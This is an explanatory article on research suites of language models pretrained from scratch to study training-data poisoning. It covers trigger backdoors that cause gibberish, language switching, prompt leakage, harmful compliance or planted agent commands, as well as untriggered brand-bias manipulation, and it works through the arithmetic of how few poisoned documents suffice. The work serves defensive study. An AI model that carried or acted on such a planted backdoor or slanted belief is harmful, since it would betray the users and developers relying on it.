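# Model suites trained from scratch to study data poisoning and backdoors

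## What data poisoning is, and why researchers pretrain models to study it

Data poisoning means placing text in an AI model's training data to change how the model behaves. Large language models are exposed to it because their developers train them on text from the open web, where anyone can publish. Since 2024, several research groups have studied the problem by training their own model suites. A model suite is a set of models trained with the same recipe except for chosen factors, such as model size or the number of poisoned documents in the data.

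### How a language model comes about

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. A model's size is its number of parameters, so a 600M model has 600 million and a 7B model has seven billion. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large collection of text. After each batch, the training program adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. Most of the model's general ability comes from this stage, after which it can continue a text but is still a poor assistant.

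Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant or an agent (a model that acts through tools, such as by running commands on a computer). It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on example conversations with good answers. Preference training follows. In one common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), the model trains on pairs of answers to the same request and learns to prefer the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a scoring rule rewards its successes.

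These stages use very different amounts of data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained their models on 100 billion tokens of web text, then post-trained them on roughly 144,000 example conversations, 9,369 preference pairs and 200 command-line tasks. A team can check every preference pair but can't read all the pretraining text, so an outsider who wants to tamper with a model has a much better chance with the pretraining data than with the small, curated sets used later.

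### Poisoning with and without a trigger

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a trigger is in the model's input. Suppose a prankster puts up a few hundred web pages on which the name of an imaginary village always comes just before a verse about soup. If a company pretrains a model on a scrape of the web that includes these pages, the model may write verse about soup whenever a user mentions the village, and otherwise behave like any other model. The trigger is the village's name.

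If a prankster fills pages in the training data with claims that leek soup is better than tomato soup, anyone who asks the resulting model about soup may get slanted advice. This is poisoning, but it is not a backdoor because it has no trigger. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) call it belief manipulation in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, and they tested it with product comparisons and factual errors. They also tested backdoors meant to make a model produce gibberish, repeat a private prompt, or comply with harmful requests.

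Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that a backdoored model can pass the usual tests because those tests don't contain the trigger. But the backdoor has no effect until the trigger reaches the model. A slanted belief needs no trigger and affects every user who raises the subject, but a tester who thinks to ask about that subject can detect it.

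### A fixed share or a fixed number

Researchers measure how much poison an attacker needs as a count or a rate. The poison count is the number of poisoned documents (or tokens) in the training data, and the poison rate is poisoned tokens as a share of all training tokens. For a single model with a known training set, you can calculate either figure from the other. But developers train larger models on more data, so the same count is a lower rate in a larger model's training set. They commonly choose the amount of data using the "Chinchilla" rule, under which a fixed amount of compute produces the best model at about 20 training tokens per parameter. A model trained on that much text has a compute-optimal budget.

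The table shows this for the four model sizes that Souly and colleagues trained, using the average length of their poisoned documents, 1,680 tokens. The 0.1% in the third column is the rate that Zhang and colleagues used in most of their experiments.

| Model size | Compute-optimal budget | Documents that make up 0.1% | Rate if there are 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12 billion tokens | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
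| 2B | 40 billion tokens | about 23,800 | 0.001% |
| 7B | 140 billion tokens | about 83,300 | 0.0003% |
| 13B | 260 billion tokens | about 154,800 | 0.00016% |

If an attack needs a fixed percentage of the training data to be poisoned, the attacker's work grows with the model. At 0.1%, a training set of a trillion tokens requires a billion poisoned tokens, or roughly 600,000 documents of this length, so larger models are safer. An attack that needs only a fixed number of documents gets no harder as models grow. It may even get easier, because a bigger training set takes in more of the web and so offers more places to plant the same few documents.

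Before 2025, most researchers set the amount of poison as a fixed percentage of the training data. The 2025 suite set out to test this assumption, according to *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, a short account from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that took part in the work. Anthropic, the AI company that also collaborated on the suite, objects that a fixed percentage leads researchers to test amounts of poison that would probably never exist in reality.

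Extra clean text might dilute the poison, but larger models can learn from fewer examples, and training on clean text that never contains the trigger may do little to undo what the model has learnt about it. A slanted belief could well behave differently from a backdoor, since clean web text contains many other opinions about soup. Researchers need experiments to find out which effect is stronger for each kind of poison.

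Besides creating enough poisoned documents, an attacker has to get them into the training data. Anthropic notes that getting any particular page included is the main obstacle, and that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could just make that page longer.

### Why released models cannot answer the question

Researchers pretrain their own models because released models of different sizes usually also differ in their training data and recipe, so any difference in behaviour has several possible causes. Nobody knows what poison the released models contain, either. Probing them for planted behaviour and comparing the large ones with the small ones would still be much cheaper. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, start from the fact that training sets are now too large for people to scrutinise. A tester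 who doesn't know the trigger is also very unlikely to find a backdoor by chance.

A released model also lacks a clean twin, meaning a model trained in the same way but without the poison. Graf and colleagues measured how often their models favoured one brand over its rival. Their smallest clean model, with 65M parameters, favoured the imagined attacker's preferred brand 55.3% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased model. With only a poisoned model to look at, they would have blamed the poison for a bias that was present without it.

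Some questions about poisoning can only be answered by comparing the poisoned model with a clean but otherwise identical one. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) study the damage that poisoning does to a model's general quality. They measure the relative rise in perplexity (roughly, how badly a model predicts text) over a clean model with the same architecture, token budget and training schedule.

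Among public models, the suite introduced by *Pythia* (2023) comes closest to being an exception. Its models share an architecture and a data order across sizes, which makes it much easier to separate the effects of size from those of the training recipe, but nobody added measured doses of poison to their training data. Developers of the largest models could fill this gap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they plant harmless backdoors at several known rates in their training runs and check at the end which ones took hold.

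### Cheaper substitutes

The cheapest substitute for a poisoned pretraining run is to poison a finished model's fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues did this alongside their pretraining experiments, using Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the lower cost let them do five runs for each setting. The 2024 "sleeper agents" study also planted its backdoors by fine-tuning.

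However, a fine-tuned model has already learned language before it is trained on any poisoned examples, and those examples come in a small, concentrated set. The experiment doesn't show whether a few poisoned documents scattered through billions of tokens would affect a model trained from scratch, or whether the effect would last through the rest of pretraining and any later training. Zhang and colleagues think training from scratch may differ significantly from fine-tuning in this respect.

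Even for fine-tuning, experiments don't settle whether the count or the rate of poisoned examples matters more. In the runs by Souly and colleagues, the count dominated. But *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes experiments that kept 600 poisoned examples, which tied a persona to a particular name, and increased the number of clean ones. With up to 1,000 clean examples, the persona appeared at most 8.3% of the time. With 20,000, it appeared 71.9% of the time in one model and 77.3% in the other. Neither count nor rate alone explains this rise, since the count stayed the same and the rate fell. Some of the rise may come from longer training, because every run made the same number of passes over its data and the larger sets therefore took more steps. The kind of clean data also mattered. In a related comparison that used general instruction data as the clean examples, the persona almost never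 appeared.

Resuming training from a public checkpoint, a saved copy of a model partway through training, comes closer to pretraining a model from scratch on poisoned data. Souly and colleagues took the 6.9B model of the *Pythia* suite at batch 71,000 of 143,000, along with the saved state of its training algorithm, and continued training under almost the original conditions with poison mixed in. They could then test different mixtures with a tiny fraction of the compute that full pretraining requires.

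Their poisoned stretches lasted only 100 to 300 steps, though, at most about 0.2% of the full run. Within those steps the poison rate was at least 0.1%, far above anything in the last column of the table. So these runs show how a half-trained model reacts to a burst of poison, but not what happens when the same documents are spread thinly over all of training. They also used a single model size, so they can't show whether size matters. One purpose of the experiment was to learn how well resuming imitates training from scratch, which requires from-scratch runs for comparison.

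### What training from scratch costs

Because the poison is part of the training data, researchers have to pretrain a new model for each amount of poison they test. Testing several model sizes multiplies the number of runs, as does repeating runs with different random seeds to check whether a result is due to chance. They also need to train matching models on clean data for comparison.

Pretraining also takes far more compute than any other stage. Hu and colleagues' largest model, with 4B parameters, took 4.5 days to pretrain on 16 Nvidia H200 chips. SFT took 7.7 hours on eight chips, DPO took 25 minutes on eight, and reinforcement learning took nine hours on four. Pretraining therefore used about seventeen times as many chip-hours as all of post-training. When the group tried lower poison rates, it had enough compute for only one seed per rate.

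The computation needed for pretraining rises steeply with model size, because the number of training tokens grows along with the number of parameters. Zhang and colleagues put the computation for their whole project at about 175 zettaFLOPs, or 1.75 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Training a single 13B model on a compute-optimal number of tokens takes about 2 × 10²² operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. Souly and colleagues trained nine such models, with three seeds for each of three poison counts, so their 13B models alone used about as much computation as Zhang and colleagues' entire project.

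Some behaviours cost more to study. A backdoor that makes a chatbot comply with harmful requests can't be tested in a model fresh from pretraining, because that model will continue a harmful text with or without the backdoor. Researchers have to finish pretraining and then put the model through safety training before they can test the backdoor.

According to Anthropic, this expense is why earlier work on poisoning stayed small. It also limits the existing suites. None of the five below exceeds 13B parameters, and Zhang and colleagues, who copied the open OLMo family, gave their models only 5% of the training the originals received. Training a suite from scratch still only approximates what a large company does, though much more closely than fine-tuning does.

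### The five suites

- October 2024: Zhang and colleagues train models from 604M to 7B on 100 billion tokens each, with three kinds of backdoor and belief manipulation, and turn them into chatbots.
- October 2025: Souly and colleagues train 72 models from 600M to 13B with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.
- July 2026: Graf and colleagues train models from 65M to 1.3B on text that favours one brand over another, of a kind that an attacker could post as web comments.
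- September 2026: Halder and colleagues train models from 135M to 1.3B and measure the loss of general quality as the poison rate rises.
- October 2026: Hu and colleagues train models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B and turn them into agents that run commands on a computer.

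## How a poisoning suite is built: sizes, token budgets, doses and measurements

To build a suite, a research team chooses a collection of clean text, a range of model sizes and a number of training tokens for each size. It writes poison documents, mixes them into the clean text and trains every model with the same recipe. Then it tests the models for the planted behaviour. Some tests also require a comparison with matching models trained only on clean text. The five teams made different choices at almost every step, and some of those choices limit what their results can show about model size.

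| Suite | Model sizes | Training tokens per model | Poison dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 604M, 1B, 2B, 4B, 7B | 100 billion | 0.1% of tokens; for gibberish also 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001% |
| Souly and colleagues | 600M, 2B, 7B, 13B | 12 to 260 billion; also half and double for the two smallest sizes | 100, 250 or 500 documents |
| Graf and colleagues | 65M, 150M, 260M, 709M, 1.3B | about 2.6 to 52 billion | 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of tokens |
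| Halder and colleagues | 135M to 1.3B | the same for a poisoned model and its clean twin | higher rates than in the attack studies |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B | 100 billion | 0.1% of tokens; some runs as low as 0.00005% |

### Clean text and model sizes

The clean text should resemble what developers of real models use. Zhang and colleagues sampled their 100 billion tokens from Dolma, the open collection behind the OLMo models, and Graf and colleagues used the web pages in its successor, Dolma 3. Hu and colleagues chose FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages, for its high quality. Someone may already have poisoned the text in these collections, but any such poison goes into the clean twins too, so it should have little effect on the comparison.

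The models in a suite share a basic design but differ in depth (the number of layers) and width (how many numbers represent each token inside a layer). Hu and colleagues used the design of Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, but started from random parameters instead of Alibaba's trained ones. Their 0.6B and 1.7B models both have 28 layers, but the 1.7B model is twice as wide. The 4B model has 36 layers and is wider still. All three use the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and the same optimization settings.

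Models of very different sizes can have similar abilities. Zhang and colleagues' 7B model is almost twelve times as large as their smallest, but it averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 47% for the smallest. The original OLMo 7B model, which had twenty times as much training, scored 63%. The team suggests that incomplete training may explain why they saw no clear effect of size for most of their attacks.

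### Token budgets

Souly and colleagues followed the Chinchilla compute-optimal rule of 20 tokens per parameter at all four model sizes, and Graf and colleagues used about twice as many tokens per parameter. Zhang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues gave every model 100 billion tokens regardless of size. That was more than eight times the compute-optimal budget for their smallest models, but less than the compute-optimal budget for Zhang and colleagues' 7B model.

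Souly and colleagues also trained their 600M and 2B models on half and double the optimal budget, which made eight combinations of size and budget. They ran each combination three times at each of three poison counts, for a total of 72 models.

A shorter training run needs its own learning-rate schedule. The learning rate controls how far each batch of text moves the parameters, and developers usually lower it gradually until training ends. Zhang and colleagues trained for only 5% as long as OLMo's developers, so they compressed the whole decline into the shorter run. Their models therefore come from complete short runs rather than long runs stopped while the learning rate was still high.

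### Poison documents and where they go

Souly and colleagues' poison documents open with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish. Zhang and colleagues wrote theirs as conversations between a user and an assistant, because they wanted the behaviour to appear in a finished chatbot. They assumed an attacker wouldn't know the chatbot's internal format, so they used the formats of five other models.

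Graf and colleagues wrote 60 short questions and answers by hand for each of three pairs of rival brands, using 40 for poison and keeping 20 for testing. Hu and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write their documents. For one kind of poison, they made 500,000 combinations from 20 technical fields, 500 topics within each field and 50 writing styles.

These choices lead to very different amounts of repetition. At a 0.1% rate, Graf and colleagues' 1.3B model trained on about 52 million poisoned tokens, all drawn from 40 texts. The comments in their study average 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, so this model would have trained on each text about 26,000 times and the 65M model about 1,300 times. The larger models' poisoned data repeated the same claims more often but was no more varied. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, could fill 0.1% of their 100 billion tokens without repeating a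 document.

An outside attacker can't control the order in which a developer's program reads the training data, so the teams placed their poison at random positions, which spreads it fairly evenly. Hu and colleagues trained their models with about 122,000 parameter updates, each on a batch of roughly 786,000 tokens. A batch contained about four poison documents on average at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, and about one in every 49 batches contained one at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents in all.

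Random placement also lets researchers compare models partway through training. At the halfway point, each of Souly and colleagues' models with 250 poison documents had trained on about 125 of them, while the 600M model had processed 6 billion tokens of text and the 13B model 130 billion.

### How large the doses are

Souly and colleagues' 250 documents hold 420,000 tokens in total. A 0.1% dose for their 13B model would be some 620 times as large.

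Comparing poison doses requires the length of the documents as well as their number. Some of Hu and colleagues' runs use 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues' 250, but each is only about 200 tokens long. Together they hold about 500,000 tokens, less than a fifth more than Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Hu and colleagues' dose is therefore far larger if a model learns a backdoor from each separate appearance of the trigger, but nearly equal if the amount of poisoned text matters.

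Token counts also help compare the two studies of gibberish. Zhang and colleagues' four doses come to 100 million, 10 million, 1 million and 100,000 poisoned tokens. Souly and colleagues' three doses come to about 168,000, 420,000 and 840,000, all between the two lowest doses of the earlier suite.

### What stays fixed as models grow

Call the number of parameters *N*, the number of training tokens *D* and the number of poisoned tokens *k*. The poison rate is then *k/D*, and the number of training tokens per parameter is *D/N*. A team that increases *N* would like to keep the poison count, the poison rate and the tokens per parameter the same, but it can only keep two of them:

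- If the count and the rate stay the same, so does *D*, and the larger model gets fewer tokens per parameter.
- If the count and the tokens per parameter stay the same, *D* grows with the model and the rate falls.
- If the rate and the tokens per parameter stay the same, the count has to rise.

The four attack suites cover all of these cases. Each row below follows one dose from the smallest model to the largest.

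| Suite and dose | Poisoned tokens | Poison rate | Training tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 0.1% | 100 million | 0.1% | fall from 166 to 14 |
| Hu and colleagues, 0.1% | 100 million | 0.1% | fall from 167 to 25 |
| Souly and colleagues, 250 documents | 420,000 | falls from 0.0035% to 0.00016% | 20 |
| Graf and colleagues, 0.1% | rise from 2.6 million to 52 million | 0.1% | about 40 |

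Zhang et al. and Hu et al. trained models of every size on the same amounts of clean and poisoned text, so any difference between sizes comes from the models themselves or from chance. This design is good for testing whether a model with more parameters learns more from the same poison, but it is a poor guide to how the risk changes in practice, because developers usually give larger models more clean text. The larger models also had less training text relative to their size, and it's hard to say how much that held them back.

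Souly and colleagues' design fits an attacker who publishes a fixed number of pages while developers scale up their models and data together. The team found that models of every size were about equally vulnerable. Alone, this result could mean that two effects cancelled out, because larger models may learn more from each poison document while the extra clean text may weaken what they learn. The runs with half and double token budgets help separate these effects by varying the amount of clean text fourfold while keeping model size and poison count fixed. A difference in vulnerability between these runs would point to the clean text, but the team only did them for its two smaller model sizes.

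In Graf and colleagues' suite, the attacker reaches a fixed share of web pages, for example by posting automated comments on them. A larger training set therefore contains more of those comments. If a large model turns out as biased as a small one, that may be because it trained on twenty times as much poison.

Their three poison rates partly get around this problem, because some combinations of size and rate give almost the same number of poisoned tokens. The 65M model at 0.01% trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and the 709M model at 0.001% trained on about 284,000. Before any post-training, the poison raised the 65M model's preference for the attacker's brand by 9.5 percentage points over its clean twin, and the 709M model's by 11.1. The two models therefore had similar biases after training on similar numbers of poisoned tokens, despite an elevenfold difference in size and a tenfold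 difference in poison rate. This is a single pair of results, and the team did not design the suite to make this comparison.

In a side experiment similar to Souly and colleagues' design, Hu and colleagues trained their 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B models on 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens respectively, or about 25 per parameter, with fixed counts of 250, 2,500 or 50,000 documents. They did not test every dose at every size, and they ran each combination they tested only once.

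Halder and colleagues varied the poison rate and compared each poisoned model with its clean twin, so they can attribute any loss of general quality to the poison. But when the total amount of training text is fixed, poison replaces clean text, so at high rates some of the loss may come from having less clean text.

### Seeds and clean twins

A seed is a number that determines the random choices in a training run, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. Souly and colleagues used three seeds for every setting. Hu and colleagues used three seeds for each setting at the 0.1% rate. With three model sizes, two kinds of trigger and two kinds of document, this made 36 poisoned models.

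Results can differ greatly between seeds. In one setting, Hu and colleagues trained three 1.7B models with the same recipe and dose. At the end of post-training, the least affected model produced the planted command on 24.4% of test prompts and the most affected on 83.5%. With a single run, the team could have reported either a weak backdoor or a strong one.

Zhang and colleagues seem to have trained only one model per setting. Graf and colleagues varied the content instead. Their reported results cover five model sizes, three brand pairs and five combinations of format and rate, which implies 75 poisoned pretraining runs. Averaging over the three brand pairs guards against a result peculiar to one pair, but it mixes differences between brands with differences due to chance.

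Only some planted behaviours require a clean model for comparison. For a backdoor, researchers can compare the same model's output with and without the trigger. Souly and colleagues did this in their main suite, where all 72 models contain poison. The trigger is unlikely to disrupt a model that hasn't learned the backdoor, since it did not make their models with only 100 poison documents produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues checked directly by giving triggered prompts to one clean model of each size, and none of them ever produced the planted command.

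A slanted belief has no trigger, so researchers have to measure it by comparing the poisoned model with a clean one. The clean model has to go through the same post-training, because post-training can shift its preferences too. Graf and colleagues' clean 1.3B model favoured the attacker's brand 52.5% of the time after pretraining and 51.3% after SFT, so each stage needs its own baseline.

Halder and colleagues match the twins throughout training. If *P* is a model's perplexity on clean text it has not trained on, *ε* is the poison rate and *t* is the point in training, their measure of damage is

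Δ(*ε*, *t*) = *P*<sub>poisoned</sub>(*ε*, *t*) / *P*<sub>clean</sub>(*t*) − 1.

A value of 0.05 means the poisoned model's perplexity is 5% higher than a clean model's at the same point in training. Comparing them at different points could hide the damage, because models ordinarily improve with more training.

### How the teams score an attack

Success rates from different suites may not be comparable, even for the same behaviour. Zhang and colleagues used another model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to compute each output's perplexity, and counted the output as gibberish if its perplexity was above 100, meaning roughly that the model gave the average token less than a 1% chance. Their success rate is the share of outputs counted as gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured how much the trigger raised average perplexity over 300 test prompts, and treated a rise of more than 50 as a success. A few extremely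 garbled outputs can pull up this average, but they get no extra weight in Zhang and colleagues' success rate.

The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Hu and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if at least one contained the planted command, a measure they call Pass@32. They also report Pass@1, the share of individual responses that contain the command. If every response had an independent 1% chance of containing it, Pass@32 would be 1 − 0.99<sup>32</sup>, or about 27.5%. The team prefers Pass@32 because an agent in use encounters the trigger many times and the attacker only has to succeed once. Pass@1 is more informative about the risk in a single use.

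Scoring a preference requires no generated text. Zhang et al. and Graf et al. checked which of two statements favouring different brands the model assigned a higher probability. This can reveal a slight bias that would rarely show in ordinary conversation, because a model can assign a statement a higher probability than its opposite and still write neither when someone asks for advice.

### Which behaviours show up at which stage

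Souly and colleagues divide planted behaviours by whether a pretrained model would produce them without poisoning. A model that has only been pretrained normally continues English text in readable English. Switching to gibberish or German after the trigger is therefore clearly abnormal, and researchers can test for it at any point during pretraining.

A jailbreak backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests. Researchers can't test for one in a model that has only been pretrained, because that model has not yet learned to refuse. To track how the backdoor develops over pretraining, they would have to safety-train every saved checkpoint separately.

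| Planted behaviour | When a test is informative | What researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | during pretraining | perplexity of the output |
| Switching from English to German | during pretraining | share of outputs that change language |
| Favouring a brand | after pretraining | which of two opposite statements is more probable |
| Repeating a private prompt | mainly after SFT | share of the prompt that reappears |
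| Running a planted command | mainly after SFT | share of prompts or responses with the command |
| Complying with harmful requests | after safety training | share of answers that a safety classifier marks as unsafe |

This is why Souly and colleagues studied gibberish in the models they trained from scratch and language switching in the experiments where they resumed training a *Pythia* model. Testing both is better than testing either alone, because gibberish is a general breakdown of the model's output, while switching to German is a specific, orderly change. Language switching is also easy to score, and the score depends little on the model's ability. Harmfulness scores depend on ability more, because a weak model may try to comply with a harmful request but write something too incoherent to count as harmful, and so look safer than it is.

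Some backdoors have little visible effect until the model has learned the right format. In Hu and colleagues' suite, the 1.7B models with the setting described above produced the planted command on an average of 2.9% of prompts after pretraining and 55.9% after SFT. The SFT data contained no poison, but it taught the models the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands, which allowed the association from pretraining to have its full effect. A low rate after pretraining is therefore weak evidence that a poisoned model is harmless.

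### What the teams released

Published checkpoints from a suite would let other researchers test a backdoor detector on models whose poison is known, without paying for pretraining. Zhang and colleagues planned to release 105 checkpoints, covering seven poison settings, five sizes and three stages (after pretraining, SFT and DPO). The seven settings are probably the four doses of the gibberish poison and one dose of each of the other three kinds, which would mean the plan left out the clean models. The team also planned to publish its training instructions and the code for generating the poison, which produces the same documents each time.

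Graf and colleagues have published code for their work, and so have Hu and colleagues. Souly and colleagues chose not to release code or data that might help an attacker. They still published their findings, partly because an attacker has to choose the poison first, and a defender who knows about the danger can then inspect the data and the model.

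## The 2025 finding that about 250 documents suffice at every tested size

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the larger model trained on more than twenty times as much clean text. The result contradicts the older assumption that an attacker has to control a fixed share of the training data. The experiment can't establish whether 250 documents are enough to corrupt models of every size, though some accounts have interpreted it that way.

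### The 72 models

The suite has nine models for each of its eight combinations of model size and token budget, three at each dose of 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. In the table, the middle budget for the 600M and 2B models is the compute-optimal one. The 7B and 13B models were trained only at their compute-optimal budgets.

| Model size | Training tokens | Tokens per poisoned document, with 250 documents | Models |
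|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 6, 12 or 24 billion | 24, 48 or 96 million | 27 |
| 2B | 20, 40 or 80 billion | 80, 160 or 320 million | 27 |
| 7B | 140 billion | 560 million | 9 |
| 13B | 260 billion | 1.04 billion | 9 |

The runs at half and double the budget show the effect of clean text at a fixed model size. They also allow a comparison between model sizes at similar amounts of clean text, since the 600M models with the double budget trained on 24 billion tokens and the 2B models with the half budget trained on 20 billion.

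### Measuring gibberish

Researchers call the gibberish backdoor a "denial-of-service" attack. For example, Anthropic says someone could put the trigger on websites to make models useless whenever they retrieve text from those sites.

To test a model, the team gave it 300 excerpts of ordinary text, first as they stood and then with the trigger added at the end. The model continued each excerpt, and the team compared the perplexity of the continuations. If a model gives the *n* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p*<sub>n</sub>, then

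perplexity = exp( −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>n</sub>) / *n* ).

The expression inside the exponential is the average loss, which pretraining reduces. Halder and colleagues use the same relation in their measure of damage. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Gibberish has a higher perplexity than readable text because its earlier words hardly narrow down what can come next.

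The team scores the rise in average perplexity rather than perplexity itself, because models of different sizes start from different levels. Without the trigger, perplexity was roughly 25 to 50 for the 600M models and under 30 for the 7B and 13B models, low enough to show that the poisoned models still wrote normally. The team reported tests with strings that resemble the trigger for the *Pythia* model and the fine-tuned ones, but not for this suite, so it's unclear how exact the trigger has to be here.

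Souly and colleagues set the threshold for success at a rise of 50 in perplexity because the text had visibly deteriorated at about that level. For a model whose normal perplexity is 30, this rise lowers the probability of a typical token from about 1 in 30 to 1 in 80.

This is a fairly low threshold for an average. A model that garbled only one continuation in nine would reach it if each garbled continuation had a perplexity 450 above normal. The exact threshold made little difference, because the runs with 100 documents never showed a large rise and the others ended with rises above 200.

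### What happened at each dose

With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size and budget. With 250 or 500, it succeeded at every size and budget.

The strength of the response varied between models, though. The next table follows the compute-optimal models with 250 documents, using approximate values from Anthropic's published charts. Each value is an average over three seeds.

| Model size | Training completed when perplexity began to rise | Poisoned documents seen by then | Rise in perplexity late in training |
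|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 75% | about 190 | about 240 |
| 2B | 45% | about 110 | 410 to 520 |
| 7B and 13B | 55% to 60% | about 140 to 150 | 400 to 500 |

The 600M model's backdoor appeared last and was the weakest, even though that model had the least clean text to dilute the poison. If dilution were the main influence, the 600M model should have been the easiest to poison. With 500 documents, the differences between sizes almost disappeared. All four models began to respond after 20% to 25% of their training, when they had seen 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and ended with rises between about 355 and 460. The two smaller models finished slightly higher than the two larger ones, so the suite provides no consistent evidence that the backdoor gets stronger or weaker with size.

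The evidence that the count matters is clearest when the curves are plotted against the number of poisoned documents a model has seen. In the 7B and 13B models, perplexity began to climb after between 100 and 150 poisoned documents, whether the training data contained 250 or 500 in total. A model trained with 500 reaches that point in half the training time, with half as much clean text between poisoned documents, but neither difference had much effect on the number needed.

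The amount of clean text also made little difference at a fixed model size. The 600M models learned the backdoor after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents at all three amounts, and the 2B models after roughly 100 to 200. The larger models may have needed slightly fewer, even where the two sizes trained on nearly the same amount of text, but the ranges overlap too much for a firm conclusion.

These runs are enough to reject the assumption that this backdoor requires a fixed percentage of the training data. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents on the 600M model trained on 6 billion tokens. At a fixed percentage, the same model trained on 24 billion tokens would need more than 400, but 250 were enough. Results from the 2B models, whose training data also varied fourfold, contradict the assumption in the same way. A fixed percentage would also raise the requirement from more than 100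 documents for the compute-optimal 600M model to more than 2,100 for the compute-optimal 13B model, but 250 were enough for both.

### Where the threshold lies

The experiment shows that the minimum number of poisoned documents for each model size is above 100 and no higher than 250. The team tested only three document counts, and 250 was the lower of the two that worked. In a passage that The Independent quoted, Vasilios Mavroudis and Chris Hicks, two of the study's authors, put the number required at "around 250", but the experiment did not measure the minimum that precisely.

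The curves suggest that the minimum could be well below 250, since most of the models began to respond after 100 to 150 poisoned documents, but they don't give it directly. A model with a dose of 500 reaches its 150th poisoned document less than a third of the way through training, when the learning rate is usually still high, while a model with a dose of 150 reaches it near the end, when each batch usually changes the parameters much less. Testing whether 150 documents are enough would require training models with that dose.

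The number of documents needed could also grow somewhat with scale, because no dose between 100 and 250 was tested. The smallest model might need 101 documents and the largest 250, and the three doses would still fail and succeed in the same pattern. To bound this growth, let *T* be the smallest number of documents that works and *D* the number of training tokens, and suppose that *T* is proportional to *D*<sup>a</sup>. The exponent *a* is 1 if the attack needs a fixed share of the data and 0 if it needs a fixed number of documents. From the compute-optimal 600M model to the 13B model, *D* grows 21.7-fold and *T* grows at most 2.5-fold, so *a* is at most ln 2.5 / ln 21.7, or about 0.3.

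Even at this upper limit, an attacker would need relatively few documents to poison a much larger model. Meta pretrained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 58 times as many as the 13B models in the suite. With *a* = 0.3, the attack would need about 840 documents at that scale. If the number instead grew from 250 in proportion to the training data, it would exceed 14,000. The 13B models responded at least as early as the 600M models, so the true exponent is probably closer to zero. But these estimates assume that the same pattern continues far outside the tested range.

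### From 13B to "any size"

Some of the overstatement began with the researchers' own announcements. Anthropic titled its post "A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size", although it acknowledged in the text that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Souly's Oxford collaborators wrote in their announcement that 250 documents work "regardless of model size or training data volume" and mentioned no limits. The AI Security Institute was more careful and wrote that 250 documents worked on every model the team had tested.

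Press coverage went further. In *A small amount of bad data can ‘poison’ even the largest AI*, Nolan (2025) wrote in Fortune that the study had affected "the largest models on the market", none of which the team had trained or tested. Nolan did note that the gibberish backdoor was a harmless example, unlikely to pose a serious risk in leading models. eWeek's *Poisoning AI Models Just Got Scarier* applied the constant count to training sets of trillions of tokens. It also listed gibberish, language switching and compliance with harmful requests as if the evidence for all three were the same. The team trained models from scratch only for gibberish, and studied the other two by resuming the training of existing models or fine-tuning them.

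The suite covers about a twentyfold range of model sizes, and Hu and colleagues note that leading models are orders of magnitude larger than those that research groups can afford to pretrain. Leading models may also differ in design. All 72 models in the suite are dense, so they use all their parameters for every token. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) contrasts them with the much larger frontier "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Nobody has shown that this difference changes the number of poisoned documents needed. Size alone seems a weak reason to expect the attack to fail. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, and nothing in their curves suggests that a 100B model would resist a number of poisoned documents that works at 13B.

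The amount of training text is a more serious gap. The suite's models trained on 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, but many developers train far beyond the compute-optimal amount because a small, thoroughly trained model is cheaper to run. Llama 3.1 8B trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. If its training data had included 250 poisoned documents, they would have appeared about once every 60 billion tokens, compared with about once every 1 billion for the suite's 13B models.

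A model could forget much of what it learned from one poisoned document before it reached the next. In the same paper's *Pythia* experiments, a long stretch of clean training weakened a backdoor. The runs at half and double the budget are the team's only direct test of extra clean text at a fixed model size during full pretraining. They suggest that the attack holds up over a fourfold range of training text, but matching the Llama model's ratio of text to model size would take more than ninety times the compute-optimal amount of text.

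The planted behaviour, producing gibberish, is about as simple as a backdoor gets, because almost any nonsense counts as success. Anthropic acknowledges that the same dynamics may not hold for backdoors that insert faults into code or bypass a model's safety training, both of which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. Souly and colleagues also leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

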